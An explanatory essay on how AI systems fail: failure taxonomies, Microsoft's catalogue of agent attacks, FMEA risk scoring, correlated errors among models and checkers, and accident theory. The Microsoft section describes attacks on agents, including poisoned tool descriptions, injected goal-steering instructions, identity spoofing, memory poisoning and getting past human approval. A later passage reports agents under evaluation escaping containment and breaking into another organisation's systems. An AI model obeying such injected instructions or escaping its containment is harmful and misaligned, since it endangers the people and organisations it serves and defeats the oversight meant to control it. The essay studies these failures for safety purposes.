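Some tasks are impossible in concept. Researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could predict criminality from a photograph of a face. A person's face has no real link to criminality, so a more capable model would not help. Other tasks are impossible in practice because developers lack the data. Software that predicts crime would need accurate records of where and when crimes happen, but police records also reflect which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. Raji and colleagues note that a task can be practically impossible for one group of developers and feasible for another, so such a task can become feasible when better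 data appear.

Communication failures concern what sellers tell buyers, so an engineer who examined only the model would not find them. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-recognition service at its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it had not known that the default needed changing.

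The engineering category also covers missing safety features, which affect whether an error stays small. Idaho used a formula to set assistance limits for people with developmental disabilities. Its builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and many people saw sudden, drastic cuts. People could appeal, but appeals stopped few errors because the officials who heard them thought they had no authority to question the formula's result.

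The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces this taxonomy in its chapter on malfunctions, so the taxonomy has reached governments. It shows the range of failures but not how common each kind is, because Raji and colleagues do not count the cases in each category.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to extract technical causes from similar public material. Their scheme, called Goals, Methods and Failures, applies to entries in the AI Incident Database. An annotator reads the press reports on an incident and records what the system was for, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose and consults technical experts to infer what kind of model was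 probably used. From the purpose and the model, the annotator infers likely causes of the failure. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to the passage that supports it.

In the first 41 incidents, annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, so a catalogue that files each failure under a single heading loses a lot of information. But 51% of all the labels were marked only as "potential", meaning they were educated guesses. The share is probably higher for causes alone, because the 51% includes labels for the systems' purposes, which are rarely in doubt. Annotators also consult earlier annotations, so a wrong guess about one translation system could influence the labels on the next.

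### One failure under three labels

A cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, separate from the Texas project described earlier, shows how much the choice of list matters. IBM used invented patients instead of real ones, and the system produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations.

No entry in the 2019 catalogue fits exactly. An engineer would probably choose either incomplete testing or distributional shift, because real patients differ from invented ones. Both labels suggest getting real records, retraining and testing again.

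Scott and Yampolskiy classify the case as accidental, very hard to prevent, and arising in testing and operation. They recommend no remedies for their categories, but if nobody could have foreseen the failure, the natural response is to watch the system closely in use and correct it quickly.

Raji and colleagues call the task practically impossible, at least in the United States, where health records are fragmented, full of errors and organised around billing. They also label the failure misrepresented capabilities, because IBM sold the product as a solution to health care's problems. On this view, further testing would mostly confirm that hospitals should not buy it. Legal action may also be a remedy, since the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Raji and colleagues think products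 sold to do impossible tasks are especially open to such a case.

The last two diagnoses are hard to reconcile. If the available data could never support the task, an expert on medical records could have warned IBM beforehand. By Scott and Yampolskiy's own definition, the failure would then count as negligent.

### Lists built on the logs of agents

Press reports cover failures that an outsider noticed. Agent logs record each step of both successful and failed runs, so researchers can compare the two.

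The best-known list of this kind is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. It covers teams of agents in which one language model might plan a program, a second write it and a third check it. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group, faults of system design, includes ignoring instructions. The second, misalignment between agents, includes disregarding another agent's message and continuing when the agent should ask a question. The third, faults of verification, includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

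Faulty approval stands out as a failure mode that is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent had approved an incorrect result in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because a failed run always contains a bad result for the checker to miss. Even so, many errors seem to become failures because the check that should have caught them did not.

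*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed group discussions among models, on subjects from medicine to finance. Many failures appeared after the agents first saw one another's answers, when they agreed too early or suppressed a correct minority view, and the groups then failed to recover. Mistakes in the first round were not the main problem. Because the study covers only failed discussions, it does not show how often discussion corrected a wrong first answer.

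A list of failure modes made from logs fits the systems that produced those logs, but it may not fit others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different owners and keep private information from each other. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST. Three MAST modes, including the loss of the conversation history, disappear because each agent keeps its own record.

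Cemri's group has since gone further and given up on a fixed list. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, describe a program that reads one system's logs and writes a list of failure modes for that system alone. Language models propose the modes and merge duplicates. Four models then label fresh logs independently, and the program accepts the list only if their labels agree well enough. Only three broad headings stay the same from one system to the next, and each corresponds to a type of repair:

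- System-level failures call for changes to the software that coordinates the agents.
- Role-specific failures call for changes to one agent's job.
- Domain-specific failures call for more knowledge of the task, for example when an agent's calculation is tidy but violates a law of physics.

The lists for six domains had little in common. The average overlap between two lists, measured as the number of shared modes divided by the number of different modes across both, was 0.14. Grouping the modes into broad families raised it to 0.50. Models agreed more with human labellers when they used the program's list than when they used a handmade one. On 117 logs that four software engineers had labelled, models using the program's list agreed with the engineers at 0.682, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the 20 categories that people had written for those logs, the score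 was 0.516.

The practical advantage over MAST is smaller. In one test, a coding agent fixed 50% of 50 software bugs without any reminder of its typical failures, 60% when it reflected in its own words, 68% with MAST as a checklist and 70%, or one more bug, with a list tailored to it. Half of the gain came from making the agent reflect at all, and most of the rest came from giving it a fixed list of named failures. On 655 held-out mathematics problems, agent teams scored 87.9% when redesigned using reflection in the agent's own words, 89.5% using MAST and 91.9% using tailored lists. Tailored lists also make it harder to study failures in general, because nobody can add up failures across systems whose lists share so few entries.

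### Microsoft's catalogues for agents

In April 2025, Microsoft published a separate catalogue of failures in AI agents. Its red team began with failures it had found in the company's own agents, had other Microsoft groups review the draft, and interviewed outside developers. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led the 2019 catalogue, contributed. The new catalogue distinguishes security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society, for example by giving some users worse service than others. It also separates failures found only in agents from older ones, such as invented facts, that matter more when a system can act.

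A year later Microsoft described this first version as "largely forward-looking". The second version, of June 2026, draws on twelve months of attacks by the red team on deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists seven new categories, which in plain words are:

1. An attacker tampers with a plugin, a tool description or some other outside component that the agent loads.
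2. Instructions that look like part of the job steer the agent towards a different goal.
3. One agent lies to another about its identity or permissions, and the second agent believes it.
4. An agent that works by looking at a screen obeys text or images that a person would not notice.
5. Misleading material from early in a long session distorts later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.
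6. An attacker abuses the standard connections between models and tools, for example by making one server override another that the agent trusts.
7. The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask permission, which helps an attacker plan.

The supply-chain entry shows what has changed since 2019, when the danger was a tampered model. An attacker can now change what an agent does by writing a sentence of ordinary English into a tool's description, without altering any code. The number of possible victims has also grown. Investigators found 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, and everyone who installed the same plugin got the same fault.

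The 2025 catalogue used an attack on an agent's memory as its main example, and the red team later saw such attacks often. One successful attack is enough to cause repeated errors, because the agent stores the false instruction and carries it into later sessions. The team also got past human approval of an agent's actions more consistently than any other safeguard.

This is better evidence than the 2019 catalogue had because it comes from systems in use. It is still biased, because a year of deliberate attacks would be expected to find mostly failures that involve an attacker. Six of the seven new categories do, and the seventh matters mainly because it helps attackers. Microsoft gives frequencies in words such as "high" rather than numbers, and they describe how often its own experts succeeded, not how often criminals do.

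### Scoring each failure mode

No company can fix everything on such lists at once. Engineers in other industries have long ranked failure modes using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates the method to 1949, when an American military standard first described it. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

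A team from several departments lists each way a part or a process step can fail, along with its causes and effects. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect is, with 10 for a danger to life. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how hard the failure is to catch, so 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, from 1 to 1,000. The team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first and works down the list until time or money runs out.

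The hospital could score two faults of its triage tool this way. The tool sometimes ranks a torn aorta as least urgent. Severity is 10, occurrence is 2 because the condition is rare, and detection is 3 because nurses re-examine most patients with low rankings. The product is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. The tool also often ranks sprained wrists too high, which makes other patients wait a little longer. With severity 4, occurrence 8 and detection 3, the product is 96, so the hospital would fix this fault first.

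The product is flawed because it gives all three scores equal weight and treats them as quantities, which they are not. On the older car-industry scale that Quality Digest describes, an occurrence score of 10 meant a failure in at least half of all cases, and a score of 1 meant at most one in 1.5 million. A tenfold increase in the score therefore represented at least a 750,000-fold increase in frequency.

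In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart issued a joint handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores with tables (AIAG, 2019). A team uses the tables to convert its three scores into an "action priority", in which severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must make an improvement or justify in writing why it will not, but it need not act on a low priority. SAE International (2021) added the tables to its standard, which, according to Barsalou, lets companies use either method.

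| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10 (torn aorta) | 2 | 3 | 60 | Low |
| 4 (sprained wrists) | 8 | 3 | 96 | Medium |

The first three rows are Barsalou's examples of failures that have the same product but different priorities in the tables. In the last two rows, worked out from his version of the table, the torn aorta still ranks below the wrists. An older rule would have served the hospital better, because it required teams to give attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product (Quality Digest, 2020).

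The aorta failure's low priority depends on its detection score of 3. If the nurses trust the tool too much and rarely re-examine anyone, the score should be 8, and the table then gives a high priority. The team has to estimate how well a human check works, and an optimistic estimate can take a fatal failure off the list of things to fix.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 sets of scores to see how much work each method would create. A team would have to make 5,141 improvements if it acted on every product of 100 or more, and 3,199 if it acted only on high priorities. Of those high-priority sets, 249 had a product below 100, so a team using that cut-off would have missed them. The scores were random, and scores for real failure modes would be distributed differently.

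Neither method has a score for how many people one occurrence harms. A faulty update from a vendor might happen only once in several years and get an occurrence score of 2, even though it affects every hospital that uses the tool. The team would have to remember to include this in the severity score.

### Failures in combination

In FMEA, a team examines one failure mode at a time. Barsalou lists this among the method's weaknesses, because some failures need several events to happen together. In the hospital's worksheet, one line might read "tool ranks a heart attack too low" and get a good detection score, since nurses re-examine such patients. Another might read "nurse skips the re-examination on a busy night" and get a low severity score, since the tool is usually right. The team has scored each line assuming that the other safeguard works. If both failures affect the same patient, neither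 safeguard works, and the worksheet has no line for that combination.

Adding more lines helps only partly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by linking each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. The causes include people and organisations, for example staff who do not know whom to alert, and failures of communication between agents. Such a worksheet would at least record the busy night alongside the low ranking.

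*The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can come from interactions between components even when every component works as designed, so checking each one cannot replace checking the whole system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same argument about groups of agents. Interaction can make a known failure mode more or less common, and it can create failures that no agent shows alone. A new version of one underlying model can change how the entire group behaves, so the old scores may no longer apply.

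## Theory: how single errors turn into large failures

The scores in failure mode and effects analysis don't account for how many people one fault harms or how often two safeguards fail on the same case. A few calculations show how much these omissions matter. The numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Many decisions, one shared fault

Let N be the number of decisions a system makes in a year, and p the probability that each decision is wrong. The expected number of errors a year is N × p. A system that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year with p = 0.001 is right 99.9% of the time but still makes about 1,000 errors.

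This average is the same whether or not the errors have a common source, but a common source lets a particular year stray much further from it. Let r be the correlation between errors in any two decisions. If r = 0, one wrong decision gives no hint about whether another is wrong. If r = 1, either every decision is wrong or none is. The variance of the number of errors, meaning its average squared distance from the expected number, is

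Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year lies from the average.

| r | Standard deviation | A pattern that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 32 errors | Nearly every year has between 900 and 1,100 errors |
| 0.01 | About 3,160 errors | About ten years in eleven have no errors, and the eleventh has about 11,000 |
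| 1 | About 31,600 errors | 999 years in 1,000 have no errors, and in the remaining year all 1,000,000 decisions are wrong |

The average is 1,000 errors a year in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy for all three systems. With r = 0.01, an auditor who visits in one of the ten good years finds no errors. Staff and insurers can plan for 1,000 scattered errors a year far more easily than for 11,000 at once.

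Even a tiny correlation has a large effect because it acts on pairs of decisions. A million decisions form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance. A correlation of one in a million is enough to double the variance.

### Chains and cascades

An agent often has to get many steps right in a row to complete a task. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99 and a single failure ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. A checker that finds and repairs nine errors in ten raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, and the task succeeds 90% of the time.

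The 37% figure also holds only if errors fall on tasks at random. If they cluster in tasks that are too hard for the agent, more of the other tasks finish without an error. In the extreme case, the agent errs at every step of the hard tasks and never on the rest, so 99% of tasks succeed. Correlated errors therefore make long tasks more reliable on average, even though they make a bad year much worse.

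Suppose each error in a cascade directly causes R further errors on average. One initial error then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), which is 2 errors for R = 0.5, 10 for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in practice the cascade ends by chance, through intervention, or when no working parts are left.

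The formula implies that checks are especially useful where one system passes results to another. If R is 0.9, halving the number of initial errors halves the expected total. A mediocre check that stops half of the errors from spreading lowers R to 0.45, which reduces the expected total from 10 to 1.8.

Averages can obscure rare, large cascades. If each error causes a random number of further errors, following a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9, more than half of all cascades end after one or two errors, while just under 2% reach 100 or more. An engineer who has seen twenty small cascades may conclude that errors in this system do not spread far.

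### Checks that miss the same errors

Suppose two reviewers check every decision and each misses 5% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of them. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. Of 1,000 errors, about 30 get through instead of two or three. The second reviewer still catches 95% of all errors, but only 40% of those the first reviewer missed, which are the ones the system depends on her to catch.

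Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two AI models that judge the same claims, and it works for any pair of reviewers. Let m₁ and m₂ be the reviewers' miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses on the same case. (The earlier r described one system's errors on different cases.) The joint miss rate is

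m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

A joint rate of 3% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.58. The joint rate can't exceed the miss rate of the better reviewer, which is 5% here. Testing each reviewer separately therefore establishes only that the joint rate is between 0% and 5%. Narrowing that range requires testing both reviewers on the same cases.

### Many institutions, one algorithm

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy to farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every farmer plants the same variety. A shared algorithm can fail everywhere at once after a shock, such as a recession that makes its training data obsolete. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also make decisions worse on average without a shock, contrary to the usual assumption that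 an accurate shared algorithm helps in normal times.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. All rankings contain random mistakes. The two recruiters make their mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

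The effect appears in a small example with three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models in the paper, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Each firm expects a better hire from the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Their two hires are then worth 2.472 together on average, compared with 2.483 if each firm had used its own recruiter.

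The loss occurs when the shared list is wrong. If the algorithm puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed her. In the example, she gets a job 88.4% of the time with two recruiters and 87.3% with the shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower because each driver sensibly chooses it.

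Their theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves both worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

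The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, firms lose about 4% of the value of the people they hire, and in another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the shared algorithm is much more accurate, everyone benefits. In another standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect. With 15 candidates and one type of random error, the second firm does better using its rival's list than an equally accurate one of its own. The theorem shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even in normal times, without a shock, but not that most shared algorithms do. If they do, the harm could be hard to notice, because it consists of slightly worse decisions everywhere.

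*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the people being judged rather than the firms, and examines whether systems built from the same components fail the same individuals. Its measure divides the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models failed people independently. If two models each fail 10% of people, we would expect 1% of people to be failed by both by chance. If 3% are failed by both, the ratio is 3.

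They first tested shared training data, using records such as German credit files and American census surveys. Each model predicted something different about a person, such as whether she had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same records or each on separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio across four types of model, though not in every setting. Error rates were nearly the same either way, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. The census failures were also more concentrated on particular individuals than on racial groups, so an audit that compares group averages could miss them.

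Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on how often systems failed together. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch shared the most failures, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. They suspect that these models picked up quirks of the one small dataset they all used, while the foundation model's broad training protected against this. On text, shared failures were most common when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that kept 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as one that altered all of them, so the number of shared parts is a poor guide to how often systems fail together.

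### How alike are the errors of different language models?

Using models from different companies may not prevent these problems, because different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offered ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

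Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because even models with nothing else in common can choose the same wrong answer when it is nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Whatever its cause, this agreement is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model that graded others overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

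Adding more checkers helps surprisingly little when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how the second sentence related to the first in each of 1,000 pairs. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli divided nine by 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.39, the factor that enlarges the variance in the first formula above, and found that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6.

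All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, less than one such item would be expected. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli calculated that the vote would have reached about 94% if the models had been independent. Human annotators also disagreed on some of the sentence pairs, so the models' errors may be less correlated on tasks with clear answers.

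AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It puts the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

The evidence on whether a different model family makes a better checker is less consistent. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 openly available models and counted how often both accepted the same false claim. When they used one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, joint mistakes rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. In the formula, the joint rate also depends on m₁ and m₂, so a more independent checker may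 be no improvement if it makes more mistakes itself.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) also found that small models err in the same direction on the same rough-estimation questions, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of eight models across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two most faithful models in the test, had a correlation of only 0.12. This runs against Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models are more similar. A buyer therefore has to measure how similar two models' errors are on the task they will be used for.

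Even a complete table of pairwise correlations doesn't show how often all the reviewers will be wrong at once. Suppose that three reviewers each get half of their cases wrong. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong in an eighth of cases. Suppose instead that the first two err independently of each other, and the third is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is still zero, but all three are wrong in a quarter of cases.

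Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. r and the standard deviation also call for caution, because two systems with the same r can have very different chances of a disastrous year.

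### The case for a shared algorithm

Shared errors can leave some people better off. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. But in another version, each firm had one job to fill and applicants chose among their offers. Successful applicants then got jobs at firms they liked better when every firm used the same model, because a few favoured applicants received many offers.

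Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that critics have overstated the danger. Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 theorem. The most common objection to monoculture is that one algorithm shuts the same people out of every opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people are left without a job whether firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even when firms share an algorithm, someone rejected for one job may get the next as the best candidate left. Separate algorithms can also exclude people. If each firm hires one person and has a different favourite, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job.

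Hedden and Raghavan also question the comparison with independent judgement. Human recruiters share biases, such as favouring attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents. A firm can profit by looking for good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, which limits how bad a monoculture can become. A single algorithm could also average the scores of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, such an average selected the best people, separate algorithms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse than that. They concede that building the average may be impractical, because someone would have to collect all the data that the separate algorithms use.

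The objection they find most compelling concerns learning. Suppose the better of two treatments happens to do badly in its first few patients. If every doctor sees the same record and chooses what looks best, nobody tries that treatment again, and the mistake becomes permanent because no one collects the evidence that would correct it. Doctors who see different records are more likely to keep using both treatments. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, separate groups with their own records identified the better option more often than one group with a shared record.

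The reply about exclusion is strong where people compete for a fixed number of places, but weaker where one person's result doesn't affect another's. If three hospitals use the same model to read scans, a patient whose tumour it misses may get the same wrong answer three times, and nobody else gets a diagnosis in her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms let more people through if everyone above a fixed score is hired. A faulty update that reaches every user on one day is a different problem, because the harm comes from the number of simultaneous errors, not from which candidate gets the job.

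### Why retraining may not help

An institution with only one dataset might try to get variety by training several models on it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that, for models that choose between two labels, whether this can succeed depends on where the mistakes come from.

Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the training records. If a model is wrong about a person because of an unlucky draw, training it again may correct the error. Cohen and colleagues prove that with a replicable learning method, the chance that all the models are wrong about such a person shrinks exponentially with the number of models. A method is replicable if training on a different sample with the same random choices nearly always produces the same model.

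Retraining does little if the records lack the relevant cases. Suppose one patient in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual symptoms. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on it may then fail the whole group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

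Models trained on separate datasets are much less likely to make the same error. If a model trained on one dataset has a 10% chance of misjudging a certain patient, the chance that three models trained on independent datasets all misjudge her is 0.1%. A hospital that wants a second opinion on its triage tool therefore gains more from a model trained on different records, or from a nurse who has seen such patients, than from another model trained on the same records.

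### Complexity, coupling and layers of defence

The formulas do not explain why errors share a cause or why nobody stops them from spreading. Researchers who study disasters in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight have proposed explanations, and two papers from 2026 apply them to AI.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly, with no slack for anyone to intervene. His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding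 of the reactor's condition.

Complexity adds connections that engineers did not count, so the real R is higher than they think. Tight coupling raises R by leaving less time to catch an error before it causes the next one. Perrow also warned against multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate parts and treating the tiny result as proof of safety, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The two-reviewer calculation shows that such a product can be wrong by a factor of twelve.

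For AI, Perrow's theory predicts that agents which act on one another's outputs within seconds will produce larger cascades than the same agents with delays or human approval between them. Researchers can test this by adding a delay between agents and changing nothing else. The broader claim that accidents are inevitable is much harder to test, because it sets no date by which an accident must happen and analysts often judge a system's complexity only after it has failed.

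The psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the outputs and have staff review whatever the filter flags. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases independently, only 0.1% get through all of them.

Kroll and colleagues criticise the model for assuming that failures are random. This criticism applies more to the popular version of the model than to Reason's own theory, in which a management decision such as cutting staff can open holes in several layers at once. A company with good logs can easily check the assumption by multiplying the miss rates of the layers and comparing the product with the share of errors that got past all of them, much as Kohli did for the panel of AI judges.

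### Accidents without a broken part

The engineer Nancy Leveson sees accidents as failures of control. A system stays safe as long as people and machines keep it within certain limits. To do that, they need accurate information, authority and enough time. Her theory therefore also covers accidents in which every component works as designed.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 are a partial example. A sensor gave false readings, and software that relied on this sensor alone responded as designed, repeatedly pushing the nose down. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued to regulators that the software's success in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots.

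Kroll and colleagues make the same argument about AI. Benchmarks, output filters and red-team tests mostly measure components, so good results do not show that a deployed system is safe. They add that a "human in the loop" often takes the blame without real control, for example when a nurse must catch a chatbot's dangerous drug advice but lacks the information to do so.

Their argument implies that the same model will cause different amounts of harm in different organisations and that its benchmark scores will predict little of the difference. Researchers could test this by comparing many deployments of one model, but they would need to know how often each organisation used it as well as the number of harmful events. If benchmark scores predicted harm well, the argument would be much weaker.

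Kroll and colleagues also reject the view that AI is so new that safety experts must start again. They have a good case for triage tools and chatbots, since poor information and unclear authority cause trouble with any technology. Their argument may apply less well to highly capable agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation chained several exploits together, escaped their containment and broke into another organisation's live systems. Leveson's method can treat such an agent as one more thing to control, but the agent, unlike a valve, can search for a way around its safeguards.

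### Getting used to warnings

Controls can also weaken slowly while everyone follows the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but as shuttles kept returning safely, managers and engineers came to see the damage as acceptable. The evening before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but by then the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to delay. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. She did not think anyone had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

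A run of successes reassures people more than it should. After n independent uses without a failure, a failure rate as high as about 3/n is still plausible, because a system with that rate would get through n uses without failing about one time in twenty. Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before Challenger's last flight, a record compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. An AI agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without harm could still cause harm in about 0.3% of future tasks, or more if the first 1,000 were much alike.

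Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories are drifting in a similar way. They describe four causes, each with a parallel in an earlier disaster:

- Pressure to release products makes those who want more testing prove that there is a danger, as happened before the Challenger launch.
- Past releases without a catastrophe count as evidence that the next, more capable model is safe.
- Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on a release. At Three Mile Island, too, information about the plant's problems existed but did not reach those who could act on it.
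- Companies write and apply their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the American aviation regulator.

These parallels are plausible but weak evidence of what will happen. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Organisations can tolerate deviations for decades without a disaster, and those that do are rarely written about. The escape of July 2026 shows that containment failed, but it doesn't by itself show that staff had grown used to warnings.

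The theory predicts that laboratories will loosen their safety thresholds after uneventful releases, without new evidence that the thresholds were too strict. Outsiders could check this by comparing dated versions of the laboratories' safety policies. Researchers would have to agree in advance on what counts as loosening, because after an accident almost any revision can look like drift.

### Can careful organisations avoid accidents?

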